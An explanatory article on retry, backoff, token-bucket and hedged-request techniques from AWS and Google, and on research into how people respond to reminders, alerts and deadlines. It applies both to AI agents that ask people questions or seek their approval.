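Once every client has reached the cap, they all keep retrying at a constant rate. To prevent this, Amazon usually limits the number of retries too, and passes the failure back to the program that made the original request, which has often stopped waiting by then.

Retries, which Amazon calls "selfish", do the most harm when overload is causing the failures, because they add to the load and can prolong the overload after the original fault is gone. Amazon also says clients have almost no way to coordinate on the right number of retries, so its remaining rules limit each client separately.

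Amazon sets the timeout at p99.9, which requires more data than an agent is likely to have about one person. The calculation that gave 59 answers for the p95 gives about 3,000 for the p99.9. An agent that asks a person five questions per working day would need more than two years to collect that many. Amazon also adds padding to the timeout when a server's p99.9 is close to its median, since a slight slowdown would otherwise push many requests past the timeout.

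Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. Amazon describes a customer's request that passes through five layers of services and ends at a database. If each layer tries three times, the database can receive 3^5, or 243, queries for that one request. Amazon usually retries at only one layer. Google's guidance, according to Redisson, is to retry at the layer immediately above the one rejecting requests.

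An agent's questions can multiply in the same way. Suppose a coding agent asks its coordinating agent up to three times, the coordinator forwards each request up to three times, and the chat program shows up to three notifications for each message. One unanswered question can produce 27 notifications. Only the component that contacts the person should send reminders, and the others should wait for it to report back.

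Even at one layer, a widespread failure can nearly triple the load if every client makes three attempts. A token bucket limits this. It holds a fixed number of tokens, and each retry removes some while successful requests restore some. In the AWS libraries, the bucket starts with 500 tokens. A retry after a brief fault uses 14, which the client gets back if the retry succeeds. A request that succeeds the first time restores 1. When the tokens run out, the client still sends new requests but reports any failure at once instead of retrying. In the 2026 update, AWS raised the number of tokens used per retry from 5 to 14 so that clients would stop retrying sooner during long outages.

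AWS estimates that the bucket starts to drain when more than about 22% of requests fail. That figure holds if each attempt fails independently. A request that fails on all three attempts uses 28 tokens, so if failures persist in this way, one failing request in 29 is enough to cancel out the tokens from the successes. A person's silence is closer to this case, since someone on a plane will miss the reminders as well as the question.

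Redisson reports that each Google client stops retrying when retries exceed 10% of its requests, which generally limits the extra load during a widespread failure to about 10%. Under the same limit, an agent that asks five questions a day could send roughly one reminder every two days.

If agents use such a budget, all the agents asking the same person should share it. The AWS bucket typically belongs to a single client and isn't shared across machines. If ten agents each had their own budget of three reminders, one developer could get 30. A shared budget of three would make the agents choose which questions most need a reminder.

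### When backoff reduces the load

Brooker had popularised jitter without explaining its limits, which he addressed in *What is Backoff For?* (2022). He argues that the benefit of backoff depends on how long the overload lasts. During a short spike, roughly as long as clients are willing to wait, backoff moves retries to a time when the server can handle them. During a longer overload, it helps only if it reduces the total work.

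Whether backoff reduces the total load on a service depends on the clients. A worker that waits for each request to succeed or fail before starting the next sends fewer requests overall when it backs off. On a website with a million visitors a day, backoff doesn't reduce the number of first tries, because new visitors arrive without knowing that others have backed off. The postponed retries also form a hidden queue, which the service must clear before it has fully recovered.

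Brooker checked this by simulating retries with and without backoff, and with and without a token-bucket limit. With very many independent clients, backoff had almost no effect on how much the retries multiplied the traffic. With a few clients that each waited for one request to finish before starting the next, backoff reduced both first tries and retries.

An agent that stops work until it gets an answer can't ask its next question until the current one is settled, so waiting longer before sending a reminder doesn't add to a backlog of new questions. An agent that carries on with other steps may produce a second and third question while the first is still open. It then behaves more like several independent clients.

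Suppose a developer can answer 40 questions a day, and ten agents of this second kind ask five a day each. The backlog grows by ten questions a day however carefully the agents space their reminders, and after a working week 50 questions are waiting. The backlog stops growing only if the agents ask fewer questions, for example by looking up answers in existing records or getting one decision that covers several similar cases. Backoff would still help on a day when the developer is in meetings until noon and can catch up in the afternoon.

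### Reminders from one agent to one person

Growing waits and a limit on retries both work well for an agent with a single question. Suppose the agent asks a developer at 10:00, waits 30 minutes before its first reminder, and doubles the wait each time. It sends reminders at 10:30, 11:30 and 13:30. If it still has no answer at 17:30, it stops and tells whoever assigned the task that it is blocked. With a reminder every half hour, the developer would have received 14 by 17:00. Capping the wait without limiting the number of reminders would also be a mistake, because with a one-day cap the agent would send a reminder every day for as long as the developer is away.

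Doubling the wait between reminders makes the later gaps long, so a developer who returns at 13:35 gets no further reminder that day. On a network, such a gap would delay the data, because a lost packet leaves the receiver with nothing to read. It matters less here, since the original question and three reminders are still in the developer's inbox.

The AWS libraries also sort failures before deciding whether to retry, and agents could do the same:

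| What the agent receives | Equivalent failure in the AWS libraries | Sensible next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chat program reports that it could not deliver the message | Brief fault | Send it again soon |
| "I'm in a meeting, ask me after three" | Service asks the client to slow down | Wait until three |
| "No, don't change that table" | Access denied | Do not ask again |

Some AWS services specify how long the client should wait, but the client adds at most 5 seconds to its own calculated wait. An agent shouldn't limit a person's request this way. If a developer says to wait until three o'clock, the agent shouldn't send a reminder at noon, even if the backoff formula schedules one. Accepting a refusal matters most, because an agent that treats "no" as a failed attempt and asks again may eventually get a yes from someone who is tired of answering.

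Jitter doesn't help an agent waiting on a person, since no other client is competing, and it may do harm. *The default jitter* reports a program whose fifth wait could have been anything up to 16 seconds but was only 0.8 seconds. With a 30-minute base, full jitter could likewise send the first reminder a minute after the question.

Suppose 20 agents hold their overnight questions for the same reviewer, who starts work at 08:45. All 20 messages arrive together, much as the machines waiting to use an Ethernet cable all start sending when a transmission ends. If the agents spread the messages randomly over an hour, the reviewer gets one about every three minutes. Spreading requests out helps a server because it lowers the peak load without adding work, but it would interrupt the reviewer 20 times, so one message with all 20 questions would probably be better. The most urgent questions should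 come first in that message, or go out separately, so that the reviewer doesn't find them an hour later.

*Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes randomness as a way to avoid systematic mistakes when there isn't enough information to do the right thing. Machines on a shared channel had no other way to coordinate, but agents in one company can usually put their questions on a shared list. Jitter is still useful for agents that can't see one another, such as those of several companies writing to the same supplier. For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine a fixed offset instead of a new random one each time, which makes any overload easier to trace. Agents that ask questions regularly could also use fixed offsets, so that the person knows when to expect them.

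### Two approvals for one payment

Amazon treats a request that changes something as unsafe to repeat unless it is idempotent, meaning that repeats have no further effect. Repeating a question to a person can also be unsafe, even though the question only asks for information, because the answer may trigger an action and two answers may trigger it twice.

Suppose an agent asks a finance manager to approve a payment of €4,200 to a supplier. Half an hour later it sends a reminder with its own approval button. The manager approves the original message on a phone, then later sees the reminder on a laptop and approves that too. If each approval starts a transfer, the supplier receives €8,400.

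Some Amazon services prevent this kind of duplicate with an identifier. The instruction that starts new virtual servers, for example, can carry a token that marks a repeat as the same request. The agent can use the same method:

1. Before asking, the agent creates an identifier for this payment and saves it with the supplier, the invoice number and the amount.
2. It puts the identifier in the question and in every reminder, so both approval buttons send back the same one.
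3. When the first approval arrives, the payment program marks the identifier as used and starts the transfer.
4. When the second arrives, the program finds the identifier already used and replies that the payment has been approved, without starting another transfer.

The program has to check the identifier and mark it as used in a single step, or two approvals that arrive together could both pass the check. It should also send the identifier to the bank, if the bank supports this, because the transfer request can time out after the money has moved. If the agent crashes and restarts, it must reuse the saved identifier, since a new one would make the reminder look like a different payment.

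If an identifier were based only on the supplier and the amount, the program would block payment of a second genuine €4,200 invoice from the same supplier as a duplicate. If the amount on an invoice changes, the agent has to cancel the old identifier and create a new one, so that an approval of €4,200 can't release a payment of €5,200.

People can also answer a request and its reminder differently. The manager might approve the original message, then notice a mistake in the invoice and decline the reminder. The identifier shows that both answers concern the same payment, but someone still has to decide which one counts. If the money hasn't moved, the program should cancel the transfer. If it has, the agent should tell the manager and ask whether to try to recover it.

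## How people respond to reminders, repeated alerts and deadlines

Engineers who program a client to retry requests assume that the second copy has a fresh chance of a quick reply, and that sending it won't change how the server answers later requests. Researchers have tested both ideas on people, using postal questionnaires, charity emails and the alerts that doctors see in patient records. Others have studied whether officials make worse decisions just before a deadline. None of these studies involved AI agents, but people who get reminders or time-limited questions from an agent are in much the same position as the people studied.

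### Reminders and forgotten messages

The Cochrane review *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* combines 24 controlled trials, with 53,555 participants, in which researchers wrote to or phoned people who had not returned a postal questionnaire. Follow-up multiplied the odds of a response (the number of people who respond divided by the number who don't) by 1.33. If half would have responded without follow-up, the share rises to 57%. If a fifth would have, it rises to 25%.

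The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.18 to 1.49, but results vary between trials by much more than chance would explain. Statistical tests also suggest selection bias, such as trials with disappointing results going unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller.

Several rounds of reminders can raise response rates substantially. *Interventions influencing patient-reported outcomes (PROs) response rates in cancer*, a review of surveys of cancer patients, describes one by Bulkley and colleagues that used repeated phone reminders and reached a response rate of 71%. The first mailing brought in 27.4%, and later rounds brought in 22% and 20.5%. These are about 27%, 30% and 41% of the patients who had not yet responded. The chance of a reply didn't fall with each attempt, which is consistent with the engineers' assumption. But the later rounds may have done so well because a phone call is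 harder to ignore than a letter.

Reminders work because a forgotten message is much like a lost packet. Waiting longer will not produce a reply, but sending a second copy might. An experiment in *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) shows how quickly people forget. The researchers emailed 17,391 past donors to the Danish charity DanChurchAid and asked them to donate within ten days. After a week, they sent a reminder to a random half, except those who had already donated or unsubscribed.

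Nearly all donations came on the day of an email or the day after. In the group that got no reminder, donations did not rise again as the deadline approached. Damgaard and Gravert conclude that people either gave at once or forgot, much as Kalman and colleagues suggested for email replies.

An agent therefore has good reason to send a first reminder long before it can be confident that no answer is coming. It may also be able to give notice of a question before asking it. In 59 trials in the Cochrane review, telling people that a questionnaire was on its way multiplied the odds of a response by 1.36, about as much as following up afterwards. An agent that expects to need a decision about a database could tell the developer in the morning that the question will come at about three o'clock. The developer might then keep time free, and the agent would not have to guess what a silence meant.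 But the results of these trials also varied widely, and an advance notice is one more message for the developer to read.

### What a reminder costs

The charity's reminder also led people to leave its mailing list:

| | One email (8,692 people) | Email and reminder (8,699 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donated | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The charity lost about eight extra subscribers for each extra donor. The evidence for the loss is much stronger than for the gain. If reminders had no effect on donations, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in unsubscriptions. Part of that difference may have arisen because people in the reminder group received two emails with an unsubscribe link and the others received one. Some of those who left might have unsubscribed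 at the next email anyway.

Damgaard and Gravert's second experiment shows that people also react to the number of messages they expect. The charity sent 43,591 people an appeal that differed between groups by one sentence. In the group told that subscribers usually get an email a month, 0.49% unsubscribed. In the group also told that only one email would come in the next three months, 0.30% unsubscribed. The two groups were equally likely to donate. An agent could similarly promise in its reminder not to ask again that day, as long as it keeps that promise.

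Damgaard and Gravert estimate from the unsubscriptions that each message causes the recipient annoyance equivalent to losing $2.35, about 5% of the average hourly wage in Denmark, or three minutes' pay. The estimate is rough because it depends on a model in which people weigh a year of future emails against the chance that they will want to donate. It is still useful evidence that reminders burden recipients even when they cost nothing to send. After allowing for the donors it lost, the charity gained only about $0.18 for each person it reminded.

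A developer who can't unsubscribe from a coding agent's questions can still mute its notifications or give it blanket permission to proceed. Muting leaves the agent's later questions unanswered, including important ones. Blanket permission is worse, because the agent then carries on without the check that its questions were meant to provide. When a client retries too often, a server may slow down or reject its requests, but it does not start approving every request.

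### Repeated alerts in patient records

Doctors have received frequent automated prompts for longer than software developers have. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. Together they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, usually when they opened a patient's record. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders they received.

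Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Those above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8%, compared with 26.7% for those below it. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. After adjusting for differences such as how many illnesses the patients had, Ancker and colleagues found that the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats.

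If the extra reminders caused the whole drop, sending more could reduce total acceptances. Going from three reminders per visit to four would give a third more chances to accept, but with a 30% lower acceptance rate, total acceptances would fall by about 7%.

The study can't establish that cause, because it compares clinicians who differ in many ways besides the number of reminders they get. For example, clinicians who received more drug-safety alerts per visit accepted reminders about care nearly twice as often, which Ancker and colleagues attribute to an unmeasured difference between patients. Similar differences could explain the 30% figure. The earlier work that Ancker and colleagues cite is also mixed. A systematic review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override, but at one hospital, pharmacists' override rate fell from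 93% to 86% after the hospital dropped irrelevant alerts.

The repeated reminders are the closest match to an agent that asks the same question again. Later reminders about the same patient failed 88% of the time if the clinician had overridden the first one, and 52% of the time if the clinician had accepted it. Some clinicians override nearly everything, which would explain part of this gap. But a reason for saying no often still holds a few months later, for example if the patient has refused the vaccine. A repeated request is therefore less likely to succeed when the person has already considered it and decided against it.

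Some people refuse by not answering. An agent can make this less common by offering a quick way to reply "no" or "not now". A reminder to people who still haven't answered is then more likely to reach someone who forgot.

People might also stop noticing a prompt simply because it has been around for months. Ancker and colleagues tested this with six new reminders and found an early peak followed by a decline for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. They suspect this was because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, however. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

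The timing and content of alerts matter too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they have opened it for another reason. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, so doctors wouldn't have to keep the tests in mind. An agent could similarly hold its questions until the developer reaches a natural break.

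When alerts are frequent and often wrong, people may turn them off. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors. In some studies, staff had deliberately disabled the alarms.

Fatigue lowers the rate at which clinicians accept reminders, because dismissing a reminder lets them get back to work. It would probably raise the approval rate for an agent's requests, because a developer usually gets the agent moving again by clicking "approve". A team that judged its agent's questions by the approval rate could therefore think reviewers were satisfied when they were exhausted.

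### A queue that reminders can overload

Reminders also take up time that the person could spend on other questions. In an invented example, a reviewer needs five minutes per question on average and so can handle 12 an hour. Agents send 10 questions an hour, and each agent asks again if it has no answer after 30 minutes.

The simplest queue model assumes that questions arrive at random, handling times vary randomly around the average, and the reviewer takes questions in order. If the reviewer can handle 12 questions an hour on average and a questions arrive per hour, the share still unanswered after t hours is e^(−(12 − a) × t). When 10 arrive per hour, e^(−1), or 37%, are still unanswered at a 30-minute limit.

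| | 10 questions an hour | 6 questions an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to an answer | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Unanswered after 30 minutes | 37% | 5% |
| Demand if agents ask each of those again | 13.7 an hour | 6.3 an hour |

Suppose a duplicate takes as long to handle as an original. The reviewer could have kept up with 10 questions an hour, but reminders raise the load to 13.7 messages an hour, which is more than the reviewer can handle. The backlog grows, so more questions pass the 30-minute limit and more reminders go out. Once every question passes the limit, the agents send everything twice, and the reviewer receives 20 messages an hour and falls behind by eight more every hour.

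At 6 questions an hour, the queue normally stays stable. Reminders lengthen it slightly, which triggers a few more reminders, and demand settles at about 6.4 an hour. But if the reviewer returns from a long meeting to an hour's backlog, every new question will wait more than 30 minutes and the agents will ask it twice. Demand then rises to 12 an hour, which is all the reviewer can handle, so the backlog tends to persist until the agents stop sending reminders.

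The assumption about duplicates is pessimistic, since a person who recognises a question can usually deal with it faster the second time. At 10 questions an hour, the originals take 50 minutes of each hour. If a duplicate takes less than a minute, the reviewer can keep up even when the agents ask everything twice. Agents should therefore make duplicates as quick to handle as possible, by attaching the reminder to the original question and withdrawing both as soon as the reviewer answers either. If each reminder opens a new request that the reviewer has to read from the start, the assumption is about right.

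### Drug approvals just before a deadline

An agent that needs a faster answer can set a deadline instead of sending more reminders. The best-known evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of official decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and the FDA aims to decide 90% of applications within a time limit. The limit is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997.

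*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that these deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. It uses data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, the sixth month had no such surge. For other drugs, the surge came in month 12 under the first limit and in month 10 under the second.

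It is much less certain whether the rush made the decisions worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported a link in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, they found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a severe warning on the label or withdrawal from the market as a safety problem.

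The FDA objected within a day. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted leaving out four or five severe warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

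By that count, only 28% of approvals came near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides disagreed about which drug approvals had been rushed and which drugs had later caused harm.

The 2012 paper re-examined the question using 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, and how many drugs for the same disease were already available. Approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later severe warning by 3.27 and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons by 6.92. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers cut short the final discussions, including those about label warnings. They also point out that the FDA's incentives favor meeting deadlines, because a missed deadline is obvious at once and may cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, whereas a bad approval may take years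 to come to light.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, reanalyses the data and argues that the 2012 paper contains clear errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data and those explanations included, it finds no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) goes further and suggests that reviewers could not have foreseen most of these safety problems from the information they had. If so, more time would not have helped. The evidence that deadlines bunch approvals together is strong, but the evidence that they make approvals less safe is weak while the two sides disagree about the data.

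### Deadlines that nobody set

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, compare approvals across calendar dates, which avoids the dispute over which drugs were near a deadline. December accounts for 15% of US drug approvals and 21% of those in a sample from Europe and Asia, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rise in the last ten days of each month. They rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and in the week before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West.

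No formal target explains this pattern, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September and the agencies' time limits run from the date of each application. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in these periods later had more reports of harmful effects, including deaths, even after adjustment for the disease and market size. The reports were worst for drugs approved in a busy December after a slow year.

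Cohen and colleagues checked whether officials leave the hardest cases until December or companies time their applications to arrive then, and found no sign of either. But reports of harmful effects are incomplete, and widely used drugs attract more of them. The data also lack the dates of rejections, so nobody can tell whether hurried officials also rejected more drugs. Even so, the study provides some evidence, independent of the disputed records, that haste lowers quality.

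### What a visible clock might do to an answer

A search server that runs out of time can mark its results as incomplete, but when a person runs out of time and clicks "approve", the answer looks the same as a careful one. If a countdown makes people hurry, the agent will get faster answers and may have no sign that they are worse.

How much a countdown hurries the developer depends on what the agent does when time runs out. The FDA's deadlines matter because missing them has consequences. If an agent keeps waiting after the countdown ends, the developer loses nothing by taking longer. But if it proceeds, a developer who needs five minutes to check a configuration file but has one minute left must answer without checking or lose the chance to answer. "No" would be the safer quick answer, but it may also require explaining what the agent should do instead, so a hurried developer may find it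 easier to say yes.

Drug review otherwise differs greatly from approving an agent's actions. A team spends months on a drug application, which can run to 100,000 pages, while a coding agent may need only a yes or no about one command. A developer also has a stronger reason for care than a drug reviewer, because a developer who approves the wrong database change may find out within minutes and has to repair the damage. The odds ratios from the FDA studies therefore can't be used to estimate how many bad approvals a ten-minute timer would cause.

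The desk-clearing that Cohen and colleagues describe is closer to what developers face day to day, because it requires neither a long review nor a penalty. A developer with eight open questions at 17:50 on a Friday has a reason to approve them quickly even if no agent shows a timer. An agent can allow for both kinds of hurry by recording when each approval arrived and how long the person had to read the question. If someone approves a permanent change to production seconds before a timer expires, or after giving five other approvals in the same minute, the agent should ask them to confirm it when they have more time.

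## Hedged and tied requests at Google

A retry or a reminder goes back to whoever hasn't replied. If several servers hold the same data, a client can instead send a copy of its request to another server and use whichever reply comes first. *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems* (Joshi, Soljanin and Wornell, 2015) cites a 1975 method for sending packets over several network routes at once as an early example. Dean and Barroso introduced the term "hedged request" in *The Tail at Scale*, which shows how to get most of the benefit with a few extra requests.

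### How rare delays become common

If a job needs n replies and each is late with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is late is:

- 1 − (1 − p)^n

This formula gives the 63% in the standard example of 100 servers that are each slow 1% of the time. If an agent's task needs ten approvals and each is late 5% of the time, the task is late 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Even very rare delays matter in large jobs. If a job needs responses from 2,000 servers, and each server takes over a second for one request in 10,000, almost one job in five takes over a second.

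Dean and Barroso measured this effect in a Google service that passes each request down to a very large number of "leaf" servers and combines their replies:

| Replies the service waits for | Median | p95 | p99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leaf server, chosen at random | 1 ms | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| 95% of leaf servers | 12 ms | 32 ms | 70 ms |
| All leaf servers | 40 ms | 87 ms | 140 ms |

Half of the 140 ms at the 99th percentile goes on waiting for the slowest 5% of servers.

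A server can be slow because other programs are using its disk, maintenance has started or requests have queued up. Engineers can reduce some of these delays, for example by running maintenance on every machine at the same time, so that only requests during that short period are slow. If they staggered it instead, some machine would always be slow, and a job that needs all of them would always wait. But Dean and Barroso consider it infeasible to remove every cause of delay in a large shared system, so they look for ways to get fast replies from a group of servers even when some are slow.

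### Hedged requests

A hedged request works as follows:

1. The client sends the request to the replica that seems best placed to answer it.
2. It waits for the 95th percentile of the latency for that kind of request.
3. If it still has no reply, it sends a copy to another replica and leaves the original running.
4. It uses the first reply to arrive.
5. It cancels the other request.

About 95% of requests get a reply before step 3, so the client sends only about 5% more requests. It can send the copy much earlier than Amazon's rule of setting timeouts at p99.9 would suggest, because it keeps waiting for the original reply. If that reply arrives just after the copy goes out, the only waste is some duplicate work.

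In a Google benchmark, a client read 1,000 values stored across 100 servers in BigTable, a Google database. Sending a copy of any read that took more than 10 ms cut the p99.9 latency for retrieving all 1,000 values from 1,800 ms to 74 ms, with only 2% more requests. The improvement is so large partly because one slow read delays the whole job. If delays are independent, no more than about one read in a million can be late for 99.9% of such jobs to finish on time. A client that needs a single value would gain much less.

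The 95th percentile (p95) is a convenient delay, but others can work better. McKinley, Yang and colleagues, in *Measuring and Optimizing Tail Latency*, describe a method by Kaler, He and Elnikety (2017) that sends copies earlier but only for a random selection of slow requests. For example, a client that can send 5% more requests could copy all those still open at p95, or a random quarter of those still open at p80. The number of copies is the same, but those sent at p80 have more time to return before the request counts as late.

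### Tied requests

Hedging at p95 does nothing for the 95% of requests that finish before the client sends a copy. A client could help more of them by sending copies sooner, but then servers would often do the same work twice. Tied requests avoid most of this duplication. They work because much of the variation in latency comes from waiting in a server's queue. Once a server starts on a request, the remaining time is usually much more predictable.

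1. The client sends the request to server A, with a note that server B will have a copy.
2. After a short delay, it sends the copy to B, with a note that A has the original.
3. Whichever server reaches the request first starts work and sends a cancellation message to the other.
4. The other server removes the request from its queue or gives it a much lower priority.

Without the delay in step 2, two idle servers would both start before either cancellation message arrived. Dean and Barroso recommend waiting twice as long as a message usually takes to cross the network, which comes to 1 ms or less in a modern data centre. In that time, the request can reach server A and, if A is idle, A's cancellation can reach B.

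Google tested tied requests on small reads from its file system, which keeps three copies of each piece of data on different machines. It ran the test on a mostly idle cluster and again while a large sorting job was using the same disks:

| | Idle, single request | Idle, tied requests | Sorting job, single request | Sorting job, tied requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 19 ms | 16 ms | 24 ms | 19 ms |
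| p90 | 38 ms | 29 ms | 56 ms | 38 ms |
| p99 | 67 ms | 42 ms | 108 ms | 67 ms |
| p99.9 | 98 ms | 61 ms | 159 ms | 108 ms |

On the idle cluster, tied requests cut median latency by 16% and p99.9 latency by 38%. Disk use rose by less than 1% in both tests, so the cancellations prevented nearly all the duplicate reads. Reads with tied requests during the sorting job were about as fast as reads with single requests on the idle cluster. Google could therefore run both workloads on one cluster instead of paying for separate ones.

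A client could instead ask each server how long its queue is and send one request to the shortest. Dean and Barroso found this less effective. The queues may change before the request arrives, it is hard to predict how long the waiting work will take, and many clients may all pick the same idle server. *Scalable Load Balancing Algorithms in Networked Systems* (2018) explains why sending copies works better. When a request waits in several queues, the server with the least work ahead of the request reaches it first, even if another server has fewer requests waiting, so the client doesn't have to predict which server will be first.

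### Partial results and canary requests

A search engine can also stop waiting for its slowest servers. Any one of Google's leaf servers has less than a one in 1,000 chance of holding the best result for a query, so leaving out a few rarely matters. Google's search systems sometimes return these incomplete but "good enough" results, though engineers keep them rare. The systems can also leave out extras, such as ads or spelling corrections, that aren't ready in time.

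Sending a request to thousands of servers also risks crashing all of them, because an unusual query may trigger a bug in every server that receives it. Extra copies would then do more damage. Some of Google's systems therefore send a "canary request" to one or two leaf servers first, and send the query to the rest only if these answer normally within a reasonable time. If the first servers crash or hang, the system marks the query as dangerous. The check adds little latency, since in the service that Dean and Barroso measured, the p99 was 10 ms for a single leaf server and 140 ms for all of them.

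### When a second copy is likely to be faster

Hedging helps only if the delay comes from the server, not the request. McKinley and colleagues divide slow requests into those held up by noise (such as interference from other programs), those stuck in a queue on an overloaded server, and those that need a lot of work. They recommend sending a copy only when noise causes the delay. A search that must examine millions of documents will be slow on every replica, so they speed up long requests by giving them more processor cores or a faster core.

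The delays must also be largely independent. Suppose each of two servers is late 1% of the time. If r is the correlation between their delays, the chance that both are late is:

- p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With no correlation, both copies are late 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, both are late about 0.2% of the time, which is 20 times as often. Without copies, 63% of jobs that need 100 replies are late. Sending two copies of every request cuts this to 1% if delays are independent, but only to 19% if the correlation is 0.2.

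Real delays often share a cause. *Low Latency via Redundancy* (Vulimiri, Godfrey and colleagues, 2013) cites measurements of packets sent back to back in pairs along the same internet route. The network lost 0.48% of individual packets and lost both packets of a pair 0.07% of the time. If losses were independent, it would have lost both about 0.002% of the time. When one packet was lost, the other was also lost about one time in seven, a correlation of 0.14. The second copy was still worthwhile, because it made a complete loss seven times less likely.

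Vulimiri and colleagues got a large benefit from sending copies to more varied destinations. They looked up website addresses by asking ten directory servers at once, the default local one and nine public ones from providers such as Google and OpenDNS. This cut the share of lookups that took over half a second by a factor of 6.5 compared with asking the best single server. They also simulated a data centre that copied the first few packets of each transfer onto a second route. The median time for short transfers fell by up to 38%, but the p99 usually fell by only 10–20%. They believe the worst delays came when most routes were congested at once, which delayed the copies too.

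Dean and Barroso's techniques mainly suit requests that only read data and for which a slightly outdated reply does little harm, such as those to a spelling checker whose word list is updated once a day. Such requests can safely be sent twice, whereas a duplicated payment request could charge someone twice.

Dean and Barroso argue that slow writes are easier to tolerate for other reasons. A service can often reply to the user first and save the change afterwards. When replicas must agree on a change, systems commonly wait for only a majority to confirm it. If a write needs confirmation from any three of five replicas, it is late only when at least three are late. If each replica is independently late 1% of the time, that happens about once in 100,000 writes.

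### When copies overload the servers

Sending a copy of a request may shorten the wait for that request, but the copy also takes up server time that other requests need. Vulimiri and colleagues point out that Dean and Barroso didn't examine how the benefit depends on load. They also note that Google's systems could cancel unfinished requests, which many other systems can't do.

Vulimiri and colleagues therefore modelled what happens if every client sends two copies of every request at once and never cancels either. Requests arrive at random, and the time to serve one is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent on a request gives no clue to how much longer it will take. If the servers are busy for a share ρ of the time without copies, the average latency, in multiples of the average service time, is:

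- one copy = 1/(1 − ρ)
- two copies = 1/(2 × (1 − 2ρ))

The 2ρ appears because copying every request doubles the load. The other 2 appears because the faster of two independent replies takes half as long on average.

| Load without copies | Average latency, one copy | Average latency, two copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 33% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 2.50 |
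| 45% | 1.82 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 2.00 | grows without limit |

Sending two copies of a request is faster only when the load is below one third. For other patterns of service time, the threshold can be as high as 50%, above which doubling the load would exceed the servers' capacity. Vulimiri and colleagues conjecture that it is never below about 26%, the figure when every request takes exactly the same time. They support this with simulations and approximate calculations but have no general proof. The estimate also assumes that handling an extra reply adds no overhead for the client.

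Their experiments fit the model well. On web servers that read small files from disk, copies reduced average latency up to a load of 30%. At 20% load, they cut 99th-percentile latency from 150 to 75 ms. But copies slowed memcached, an in-memory database, at every load they tested from 10% to 90%. Memcached serves a request in only about 0.18 ms, and the client's handling of a second copy added at least 9% to that time.

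Cancelling the slower copy changes the calculation. Joshi and colleagues measure the cost of copies by the total server time that each request uses. If two servers each work on a copy until one finishes, the cost is twice the time the faster one takes. Whether that is more or less than the cost of a single copy depends on how service times vary:

| Time to serve a request | Server time, one copy | Server time, two copies with cancellation |
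| --- | --- | --- |
| Always exactly 1 second | 1 s | 2 s |
| 1 second, plus a memoryless time averaging 1 second | 2 s | 3 s |
| Memoryless, averaging 1 second | 1 s | 1 s |
| Memoryless, averaging 1 second for 80% of requests and 10 seconds for the rest | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |

In the last row, copies save server time, because a quick server often finishes a request that would have occupied a slow one for ten seconds. In the second row, each request has a fixed minimum time that both servers must spend on it, so ten servers could handle at most five requests a second without copies and only 3.3 with them. Joshi and colleagues note that downloads from Amazon's storage service follow the second pattern, with a minimum time that depends on the size of the file.

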